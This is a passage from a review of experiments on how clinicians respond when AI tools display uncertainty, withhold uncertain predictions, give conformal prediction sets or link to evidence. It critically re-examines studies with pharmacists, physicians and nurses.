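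This is because a doctor using an aligned score needs only one cut-off for each level of her confidence. With 4 levels and 100 possible scores, she would have to learn 4 cut-offs instead of the right response to 400 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on data from two earlier studies of simple tasks, and it helped even when the alignment was imperfect. But the learner was an algorithm that received, after every decision, the result the other choice would have had. Doctors get this kind of feedback when they start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but when they transfer a patient to intensive care, they usually don't learn what would have happened on the ward.

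### CURA and models that read clinical notes

Calibration is a particular problem for language models that predict risk from free-text notes, because training them for a specific task often makes them overconfident. *CURA* (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment; Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy. The method first trains a medical language model on the prediction task, then uses the model's numerical summary of each note to train a set of small classifiers, whose predictions are averaged. To discourage overconfidence, the classifiers' training also penalises confident mistakes and pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the outcome rate among patients with similar notes, most strongly where those patients' outcomes were mixed. Despite its name, CURA does not align the score with the clinician's confidence.

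Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five predictions using MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. They compared it with the same classifiers trained without the two additions, using the Brier score, which is lower when predicted probabilities are better. With CURA, the score fell from 0.032 to 0.015 for death within seven days and from 0.064 to 0.038 for death within 30 days. Discrimination improved slightly.

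A method can improve on others and still give inaccurate risks. For intensive care stays longer than one day, CURA's Brier score was 0.085. The other results for that task suggest that fewer than 4% of the patients had such a stay. If so, a model that gave everyone the average risk would have scored below 0.04.

There is no sign that clinicians have tried CURA. Wang and colleagues list their contributions as the method, its mathematical interpretation and the experiments on records. *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know*, from their university, WashU, presents CURA as an advance in collaboration between people and AI, but it mentions no test with users either.

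## Experiments in which clinicians were shown the AI's uncertainty

An experiment with pharmacists is the most informative about how clinicians use a display of uncertainty, because its results are available separately for right and wrong advice. Most of the other experiments measured only trust or average performance.

### A histogram for pharmacists

Before handing over a prescription, pharmacists check that the bottle contains the prescribed pills. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) simulated this task online with 30 licensed US pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image of the right drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. They did this 100 times with an AI's help and 100 times without.

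The researchers randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to a plain version of the AI, which showed a tick or a cross for each of four features: the pill's imprint, colour, shape and dividing groove. The other 15 saw the same ticks and crosses with a histogram beside them. The software analysed the photograph 50 times, each time with random parts of its neural network switched off, and plotted the 50 resulting probabilities in the histogram. A green peak meant that the 50 results agreed, which indicated high confidence, while a flat spread of several colours indicated uncertainty.

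The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. To see how pharmacists dealt with its mistakes, the researchers chose images so that it misidentified 21 in every 100. In three of those 21 cases, the bottle held the wrong drug and the AI still correctly recommended rejecting it, so its advice was right in 82 of every 100 cases.

| Bottle and AI advice | Decisions in each group | Correct with plain AI | Correct with histogram |
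|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 1,500 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected against the most dangerous kind of bad advice, which is to accept a wrong drug. They base this on pharmacists rejecting the wrong drug 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% with the plain AI. But the AI gave this advice for only two bottles. With 15 pharmacists in each group, each percentage comes from 30 decisions, so the wrong drug was rejected 25 times with the histogram and 23 times with the plain AI. A difference of two decisions, in a test with only two bottles, is far too small to show that the histogram protects against this kind of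 advice.

The other rows contain many more decisions. When the AI advised rejecting a bottle, pharmacists did better with the histogram than with the plain AI, whether the advice was right or wrong. With the histogram, they followed the advice in 96.1% of cases where it was right and 13.8% where it was wrong, a gap of 82 percentage points. With the plain AI, the gap was 73 points. A display of uncertainty should widen this gap, and this result is the best evidence in the trial that the histogram helped pharmacists tell right advice from wrong.

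However, when the AI correctly advised acceptance, pharmacists who saw the histogram wrongly rejected about 53 of 900 bottles, compared with about 7 with the plain AI. These roughly 46 extra errors outweighed the gain of about 28 correct decisions in the other three rows, so overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram. Without any AI, pharmacists had accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles, almost the same rate as with the histogram. The histogram seems to have cancelled the reassurance that the AI's approval would otherwise have given.

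Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more willing to reject a bottle, whatever the AI advised. That explanation fits the results for bottles that the AI approved, but not for correctly filled bottles that the AI advised rejecting, because pharmacists who saw the histogram accepted more of those.

The researchers consider unnecessary double-checks acceptable if they help catch more wrong drugs. The number of extra checks needed to catch each one depends on how common errors are, and errors were far more common in the trial than they are in a pharmacy. If 1.5% of 10,000 bottles held the wrong drug, the AI's advice were wrong for 1.5% of bottles, and pharmacists responded as they did in the trial, the histogram would lead to about 490 more needless rejections than the plain AI and catch six or seven more wrong drugs. That is roughly 75 extra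 checks for each additional wrong drug caught. A wrong drug can kill, so the extra checks might still be worthwhile. Pharmacists might also become less wary of the histogram if nearly every one they saw had a green peak.

Some of the difference between the groups may be due to age and experience rather than the histogram. The pharmacists with the plain AI were about seven years older on average, and five of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one in the other group. The comparison with unaided work is even weaker because the researchers used different photographs for it. The trial also lacks the data needed to calculate RAIR or RSR, because the pharmacists saw the advice before making a first judgement.

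### Trust and attention in the same trial

After each decision made with the AI's help, the pharmacists rated their trust in its advice from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues published these ratings separately in 2025. According to Lester and colleagues' summary, the histogram significantly increased trust overall. The pharmacists who saw it reported more trust in the AI but followed its correct approvals less often, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to what they did.

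Webcams also recorded where the pharmacists looked. Tsai, Kim and colleagues found in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* that when AI help was available, between 19% and 26% of the pharmacists' fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell on the AI's part of the screen. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle just as often, which suggests that they kept checking the pills themselves. When the advice was unhelpful, they spent longer looking at the original images, perhaps because they had noticed a conflict and were trying to resolve it.

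The histogram also made pharmacists look at the original images for longer. Tsai and colleagues interpret this as extra mental work and warn that more information can become a burden. Yet Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the histogram decided faster than those with the plain AI in all four kinds of case, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. Both results could be true, because pharmacists could look at the images for longer and still finish sooner by spending less time elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether the histogram made the work harder or easier.

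### A traffic light for doctors using ChatGPT

Doctors who have learned about AI can still be misled by it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those offered advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those offered error-free advice.

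Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors, again with training in AI, six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to consult. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaged the ratings. The light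 was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest randomised evidence that this kind of display can improve doctors' work, although the interval includes very small improvements.

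The trial cannot show which cue was responsible, because every doctor saw either both or neither. Separating their effects would have required at least four groups: no cue, the accuracy figure only, the rating only, and both. Separating the number from the coloured light would have required even more. The accuracy figure was the same for all six recommendations, so doctors could not have used it to decide which ones to doubt. But it could have made them check every recommendation more carefully, and because half were flawed, that alone might have raised their scores.

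The high error rate also makes it hard to know whether the 7.6-point gain would hold on a ward. If that figure is an average over all six cases, the cues could have lowered scores where the advice was sound. Suppose they raised scores by 20 points when the advice was flawed and lowered them by 5 points when it was sound. The average gain would be 7.5 points if half the recommendations were flawed, but if only one in ten were flawed, the same doctors would lose 2.5 points on average. The pharmacists' response to the histogram shows that such a loss is possible.

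The light may also have been unusually good at flagging these errors because the researchers had inserted them, so the models that rated the advice had not made them. GPT-5.1 might readily detect an error that someone had added to its answer but miss one of its own, and the other two models could miss the same ones. A hospital that used this method on ordinary ChatGPT answers would probably get fewer useful red lights than the doctors in the trial did.

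A red light meant that a recommendation was rated below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so a red recommendation could still be more likely right than wrong. If ChatGPT were usually right 85% of the time, for example, a recommendation rated 80% would get a red light. A doctor who took red to mean "probably wrong" would then reject good advice. The number beside the light makes this mistake less likely, provided the doctor reads it and the rating is calibrated.

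### High and low confidence in breast ultrasound

Many diagnostic systems print a percentage next to each diagnosis. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a test of this kind of display with 28 health professionals in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without the AI, then ten with its diagnosis, then ten with a probability for each of the three diagnoses. In two further sets of ten, the AI also marked the location of any suspected tumour.

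The researchers called the AI's confidence high if its leading diagnosis had a probability of at least 90%, and low otherwise. They compared each with the set in which participants saw a diagnosis but no percentage. With low confidence, trust fell by 0.16 and agreement by 0.19 on five-point scales, and participants took longer to decide. With high confidence, trust and agreement rose by about 0.1 each, but neither increase was statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless states that high confidence substantially increased trust.

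The printed figures probably don't support the paper's most striking claim, that high confidence caused over-reliance and made the participants less accurate. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for high-confidence images (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points for low-confidence images (p = 0.675), so only the smaller fall was statistically significant.

That could happen only if the first estimate were about 30 times as precise as the other. For trust, agreement and time, the estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise. The same is true for accuracy if its two p-values were swapped, so a printing error is the most likely explanation. The significant fall in accuracy would then be for the low-confidence images, and over-reliance would not be needed to explain it, because images that an AI is uncertain about are often difficult for people too.

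Even with the figures corrected, the study could not show how the percentages affected participants' decisions. Whether the AI showed high or low confidence depended on the image and was not randomly assigned. All participants also completed the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the later ones. A better test would show the same image to different clinicians, with and without the percentage, and report results separately for the AI's correct and incorrect diagnoses. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report these separately, so the fall in agreement could mean that participants rejected more of the AI's mistakes, more of its correct diagnoses, or both.

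### Maps of where the AI is uncertain

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, built an AI that outlines diseased tissue on spinal scans to help surgeons plan operations. Nine doctors each assessed its outlines on 30 scans, 15 with the outline alone and 15 with a coloured map of where the AI was unsure as well.

In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, the uncertainty map raised doctors' average trust score from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and reduced the time they needed per scan from 45 seconds to about 39. The researchers had chosen ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A map that improved the doctors' judgement would have raised their trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the poor ones. But the researchers report trust by the doctors' seniority, not by the quality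 of the outline, so the increase could include greater trust in outlines that were wrong. The time saved is also hard to interpret, because the doctors may have found problems sooner or looked less carefully.

Doctors also rated the quality of the outlines higher when the map was present (3.7 against 3.4). This gives some reason for concern, because the map does not change the outline and may only have made the AI's work look more impressive. Trust rose most among the three most junior doctors, by 0.9 points, and least among the three most senior, by 0.4. Duan and colleagues describe this as a greater benefit for junior doctors, but it is a benefit only if the outlines were good enough to justify the additional trust. They also caution that three doctors at each level are too few to establish the pattern.

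The researchers included five scans on which the AI had plainly failed, and the map highlighted the faulty area in four of them. This doesn't show that the doctors noticed the highlighted areas, or that they would have missed the failures without the map.

The map did contain useful information about which outlines were unreliable. The researchers tested the AI on patients from two other hospitals and classed an outline as unreliable if it overlapped too little with a radiologist's. Among scans with average uncertainty above a set level, 71% of the outlines were unreliable, compared with about 10% below that level.

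From figures like these, a doctor can learn how often the AI has been right in similar cases (its local reliability). Their advantage over ChatGPT's overall accuracy in the traffic-light trial is that they differ from patient to patient. They are also easier to act on than an uncertainty score of 0.52 on an arbitrary scale, since a doctor can see that seven in ten such outlines were poor. But someone has to measure them again in each new setting. Duan and colleagues warn that their cut-off would not apply to another type of scan, another scanner or another model without recalibration.

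### Blood cells and confident mistakes

An uncertainty score can help only if it is high when the AI is wrong. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine microscope images of blood cells, each with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong despite low uncertainty.

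The experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. They may be right, but the study had no group that worked without the scores, and the experts might have agreed with even more wrong classifications if they had not seen them. In half of the 30 responses, the score wrongly indicated low uncertainty, so experts who accepted those classifications may have been using the score as intended.

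The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the AI uncertain, and they reported whether this changed their confidence in the classification. Their confidence tended to rise for correct classifications and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong ones with low uncertainty. In four of the 15 responses, experts became more confident in a wrong answer, explaining that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. Apparently, experts can find an AI more credible when its uncertainty matches their own, even if its answer is wrong.

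With only five participants and nine images, these results are preliminary. They show why researchers need to analyze the AI's high-confidence errors separately from its low-confidence ones. A display that helps clinicians with low-confidence errors may not help with high-confidence errors, or may even do harm, and an average over both would hide this.

### Asking doctors to judge the AI without new information

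Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether reminding doctors to judge an AI's advice is enough to help them judge it well. Twenty doctors in Japan each read 20 medical histories, taken from real patients by an automated questionnaire, along with the software's list of ten possible diagnoses. They had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. The researchers asked half of the doctors to consider whether the correct diagnosis was on the list and answer yes or no, but gave them no confidence score or other clue to help them decide.

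The question did not improve their diagnoses. Doctors who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points better with the question to about 13 points worse. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, although the study was small.

The question failed to help because the doctors mostly assumed that a list of ten plausible diseases included the right one. The list contained the correct diagnosis for ten of the 20 patients, which made up 100 of the 200 cases, but the doctors answered yes in 151. They recognised that the diagnosis was on the list in 87 of the 100 cases where it was present, and noticed that it was missing in only 36 of the other 100. They therefore had some ability to tell good lists from bad ones.

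When doctors judged the list correctly, they also diagnosed 54.5% of the patients correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that well-calibrated trust improves diagnosis, and the link remained after they adjusted for how common the disease was and how typical the symptoms were. But causation could easily run the other way, because a doctor who has already recognised appendicitis can judge the list correctly just by checking whether appendicitis is on it.

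At the end, the researchers asked everyone how accurate they thought the AI's lists were. The typical estimate was 72.5% among doctors who had judged each list and 45% among the others. The true figure for these cases was 50%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that repeated reflection makes doctors more realistic about an AI.

A simple statement of the AI's accuracy might have corrected the overestimate, but doctors would still not have known which lists to distrust. A breakdown by type of case would not have helped either, because the list was right for exactly half of the patients whether their disease was common or uncommon, and whether their symptoms were typical or atypical. Local reliability is useful only when the AI's errors are concentrated in cases that someone can identify beforehand.

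### Intervals around a forecast

All the displays described so far showed the AI's confidence in a label: a type of pill, a diagnosis, the class of a cell, or whether a point on a scan is diseased. The interval on a risk dashboard instead shows uncertainty about the probability of a future event, and clinicians may react to it differently.

The study closest in form was about staffing. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward's patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. Nurses and shift planners used it to decide where a ward would have too few or too many nurses. The screen showed each forecast with a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual figure 95 times out of 100.

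The participants often misinterpreted the intervals, and seeing them made participants less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, so this effect could be good or bad. The misinterpretation is more troubling, because a planner who misunderstands the range cannot tell whether it includes the number of nurses already planned.

The researchers constructed the intervals by hand to suit the tasks instead of taking them from the forecasting model. This is reasonable for a test of understanding, but the study cannot show whether the system's real intervals would improve staffing. The study also had no equivalent of a wrong diagnosis that the intervals might have helped participants reject.

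A prediction interval for staffing also differs from an interval around a patient's risk. The number of nurses a ward needs can take many values, so a range of likely values is informative. But a patient either deteriorates or does not, so a 95% prediction interval for someone with a 20% risk would have to include both outcomes, which tells clinicians nothing. A range around the 20% itself is more abstract and could be even harder to explain.

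The format in which uncertainty is shown may matter as much as the content. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which Cao and colleagues expressed the model's uncertainty as a frequency ("so many cases out of 100"). This helped users adjust their reliance on the model more appropriately. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected how good their decisions were. Rollwagen and colleagues also cite a non-clinical study in which 17 lay people predicted house prices. The participants reasoned more deliberately and relied less on a model when they saw its uncertainty.

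Two registered trials are more relevant to risk dashboards. NCT07457840 combines 95% intervals with misleading AI advice, so it could show whether the intervals help clinicians reject a wrong estimate. NCT07402668 compares a risk label with a percentage. A hospital has to decide how to present the risk itself before it can decide whether to add an interval.

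## Experiments in which uncertain predictions were withheld

When a screen displays uncertainty, clinicians must decide how much to discount each doubtful prediction, and the pharmacists who saw the histogram also discounted some good advice. Selective prediction spares clinicians this decision by hiding the doubtful predictions. It helps only if the software hides the predictions that are likely to be wrong and clinicians respond sensibly when a prediction is missing.

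### How selective prediction works

The software first computes a reliability score for each prediction. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes one method, which builds a second risk model from the same data and measures how far the two models' predictions differ for each patient. Its developers tested it on GRACE, an established score for patients with acute heart disease. Among the 1% of patients whose two predictions differed most, GRACE performed little better than random guessing.

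The developers then choose a cut-off. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes this as trading coverage, the share of cases that receive a prediction, for a lower error rate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 100 are wrong. A cut-off that hides 200 predictions, including 60 of the wrong ones, lowers the error rate among the visible predictions from 10% to 5%, but it also hides 140 correct predictions.

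Finally, the software hides the predictions below the cut-off and displays a message that it has done so. Without the message, clinicians might take a missing prediction as reassurance. The nursing commentary *Deciding with the machine* describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged anything.

Researchers usually evaluate selective prediction by simulation. They collect clinicians' unaided decisions on past cases and use those decisions wherever the software would hide its prediction. This assumes that clinicians who know a prediction is missing decide as they would without AI.

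### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The 259 participants worked in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine, and had a median of five years in practice.

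Each participant judged nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have several of them or none. Participants rated how likely each condition was, then decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four doctors had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses.

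The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant that it classified the condition as present. The researchers had rescaled the scores to put every condition's cut-off at 50, so the scores were not calibrated risks. They randomly assigned 125 participants to see every score and 134 to see a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". The second group first had to confirm that this message did not reveal whether the AI had classified the condition as present.

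The researchers chose which predictions to hide by comparing the AI's 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, with the true diagnoses, not by using a reliability score. Only about three of the 28 predictions they chose were right. Both groups could see the other 107, about 91% of which were right.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | 28 predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
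| **On the 28 mostly wrong predictions** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **On the 107 mostly right predictions** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 23% | 17% | 16% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 15% | 13% | 11% |

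Hiding the wrong predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI. It did not reduce missed treatments, which stayed about 11 percentage points above their level without AI, a statistically significant increase. When patients needed treatment, clinicians failed to treat them as often after seeing the message "the model defers to you" as after seeing a score that wrongly indicated the condition was unlikely.

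Diagnoses recovered better than treatments when the wrong predictions were hidden. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's main preregistered outcome, was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions visible and 62% with them hidden. An earlier version of the analysis gave 66%, 56% and 64%. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with abstention, but the increase was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites the study as evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments when a model abstains than when they have no model, but only the result for treatments is statistically significant.

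Part of that change could be due to tiredness or practice, because the cases without AI always came first. Only the comparison between the two groups with AI was randomized, and their rates of missed treatment were almost identical. The percentages come from separate statistical models and are not quite consistent. If clinicians wrongly treated 41% of absent conditions and missed 42% of present ones, their accuracy should have been 58% or 59%, not 55%.

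### Why clinicians may have missed treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message did not mean this. They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to think something is more likely because it comes to mind easily. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may think less about heart failure.

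Either explanation would make clinicians less willing to treat a hidden condition, whether or not the patient had it. The rate of unnecessary treatment should then have fallen below the 40% seen without AI, but it was 41%. The confidence interval around the 41% runs from 19% to 68%, so the result doesn't rule out either explanation.

Hiding all three scores for a patient would help separate the two. If availability bias is to blame, clinicians should miss fewer treatments when there is no visible score to distract them. In an earlier experiment that Jabbour and colleagues discuss, Bondi and colleagues showed people doing a wildlife conservation task either all of the AI's output or none of it. Deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI output there, but the task was too different to settle the question.

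Experience with decision support tools may also affect how clinicians respond when a prediction is withheld. Missed treatments were 13 points higher with abstention than without AI among the 181 participants who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The experienced group may have learned what a missing prediction means, but it was also older and included more doctors and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

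Abstention could also change how people treat the advice that remains. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this with personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their AI withheld advice at random, so the advice it did give was no better than that of an AI that always answered. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of it than they did from the AI that always answered, while others tended to accept less. There was no sign that abstention reduced the clinicians' accuracy on the visible predictions, which was 83% with abstention and 81% without.

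### What a real system could hide

A hospital's software must withhold predictions without access to the true diagnoses, so it will hide some good predictions and show some bad ones. In a small test reported in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human reviewers judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The language model abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11, which it could reasonably have answered.

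How well a model can identify its own mistakes also varies greatly with the task. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two models to state their confidence in answers about medical images. On one set of questions, confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, with areas under the curve of 0.93 and 0.88. On the hardest set, no method they tried did better than 0.51, practically chance. A cut-off based on that confidence would withhold right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

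By a rough estimate from the clinicians' results, hiding predictions improves treatment accuracy only if at least half of the hidden predictions are wrong, and perhaps as many as 70%. Hiding a wrong prediction raised accuracy by 5 points, from 50% to 55%. Hiding a right one would lose the 5 points gained when predictions were visible, from 76% to 81%. If the message itself also lowers accuracy by 7 points, as the fall from 62% to 55% suggests, the total loss would be 12 points.

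In the example with 1,000 predictions, only 60 of the 200 hidden predictions (30%) were wrong. The error rate among visible predictions fell by half, yet clinicians using the system would probably have made more mistakes. The differences behind this calculation are uncertain, but it shows why a developer cannot judge the effect of withholding predictions by the accuracy of those still shown. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) calls for further evidence that errors are more common among the withheld cases and that review by a doctor then improves the result.

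### Suppression in emergency department records

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tried a more realistic way of withholding predictions, using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV). At triage, their model predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. At discharge, it predicted a return to the emergency department within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or uncertain and hid them.

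The patients, their outcomes and the clinicians' original decisions were real, but no clinician saw the AI's predictions. The researchers simulated how clinicians would respond, using rules based partly on studies of computer alerts. The simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20% of warnings about other patients. They changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had.

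The table gives the area under the curve for each combination. The last column is a range because the researchers tried three auditors.

| Task and hospital | Clinicians' recorded decisions | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
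| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

When the auditors hid predictions at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, at least half of the improvement from showing every prediction was lost. Hiding predictions prevented most or all of the harm at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model. Even so, the Boston clinicians would have done best without AI.

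The discharge figures warrant some caution because the recorded outcome may partly reflect the decision to admit patients or send them home. Nearly half of the patients were counted as returning within 30 days, which is very high, and that decision predicted their return with surprising accuracy.

A more basic problem is that the simulated clinicians kept their original decision whenever the auditor hid a prediction. Hiding a prediction therefore could not make them miss more patients than they would have without AI, which is the harm the experiment with real clinicians detected. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert, and they call for a trial that compares full advice, partly hidden advice and no advice.

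In their simulation with the realistic model, error rates often differed less by race, age and sex when the auditor hid uncertain predictions than when clinicians saw all predictions. This addresses the fairness concern that hiding uncertain predictions could deny the benefit of AI to patients from groups with little data.

### Conformal prediction sets

Software can list every answer that it cannot confidently rule out, instead of giving one answer or none. Conformal prediction is a way to build such lists so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, contain the right answer.

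Suppose a model gives probabilities for the main cause of a patient's breathing failure. The developers take 99 past patients with known diagnoses, note the probability the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.15, the software will list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD | Prediction set |
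|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Pneumonia |
| B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | All three |

Patient B's doctor learns that heart failure is still a serious possibility, which abstention would not have revealed. Patient C's set excludes nothing, so it amounts to abstention. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that asking for more certainty makes the sets larger. At 95%, the developers would use the 95th probability in the ranking. If that probability were 0.08, patient B's set would also include all three diagnoses.

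The 90% guarantee is an average over patients like the 99 in the calibration group. Patient B's chance of having one of the two listed diagnoses may be higher or lower than 90%, because large sets may include the correct diagnosis more or less often than small ones. The guarantee can fail if the hospital's patient population changes.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the optimal use of a prediction set is underdefined. Patient B's case shows why, because the set omits the probabilities of 50% and 38%, which the doctor would need to compare each diagnosis with her threshold for treatment. The best size for a set also depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is listed, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Adding wrong answers to the list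 makes the guesser less accurate but does not affect the expert.

Real clinicians presumably fall between the two, but published experiments that measure their decisions when they use conformal sets are hard to find. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* also notes that it is still unclear how these sets affect human decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

Conformal prediction sets are less useful for a ward dashboard than for a diagnostic tool. For a yes-or-no outcome such as deterioration, a set with more than one answer contains both yes and no, so it is as uninformative as a prediction interval would be. Conformal prediction then becomes another way of choosing when to abstain.

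### When more misses are an acceptable price

A hospital that already shows every prediction risks little by hiding those that are mostly wrong. In the study of respiratory failure, hiding them avoided about 14 unnecessary treatments for every 100 conditions that patients did not have, and missed treatments hardly changed. But the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose which predictions to hide, so a hospital would need a mechanism that selects nearly as well without knowing the answers.

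A hospital with no AI could miss more treatments if it adopted a system that hides uncertain predictions. When the system hid its prediction, clinicians missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. When it showed its prediction, they missed about 4 fewer. If patients needed treatment equally often whether or not the prediction was hidden, the system would increase misses overall once it hid more than about 27% of its predictions. It hid 21% in the study, but the safe limit could be much lower than 27% because the reduction of 4 was not statistically significant.

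More missed cases are easier to accept when staff will soon reassess the patient, treatment can safely wait, and unnecessary treatment does serious harm. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment. The same concern applies to sepsis, for which a warning system that withholds uncertain predictions is already in use.

Where delay is dangerous, the software could request specific information instead of only withholding its prediction. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from passing the case to a clinician. A message that the score needs a new lactate result would give a nurse something to do, and would be harder to mistake for good news than a withheld score.

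## Experiments on links to source records and cited evidence

Software that hides uncertain predictions will still show a wrong one if its estimated uncertainty is low, as can happen when the prediction is based on another patient's laboratory result. A link to that result gives the clinician a chance to find the mistake. None of the studies described below compared the same risk score with and without links, so the evidence for links is indirect.

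### Three kinds of evidence trace

An evidence trace can link to the patient's own data, to a passage from the record shown beside a generated summary, or to published research. Each kind of link can reveal some errors but not others.

| Trace | Error it can expose | Error it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the result, note or time stamp behind a score | The value is old, mistyped or from another patient | The model gives a correct value too much or too little weight |
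| Passage from the record beside a generated summary | The summary misstates a value, date or diagnosis | The summary leaves out something important |
| Citation to published research | The research does not support the advice, or studied different patients | The model has misjudged this patient's risk |

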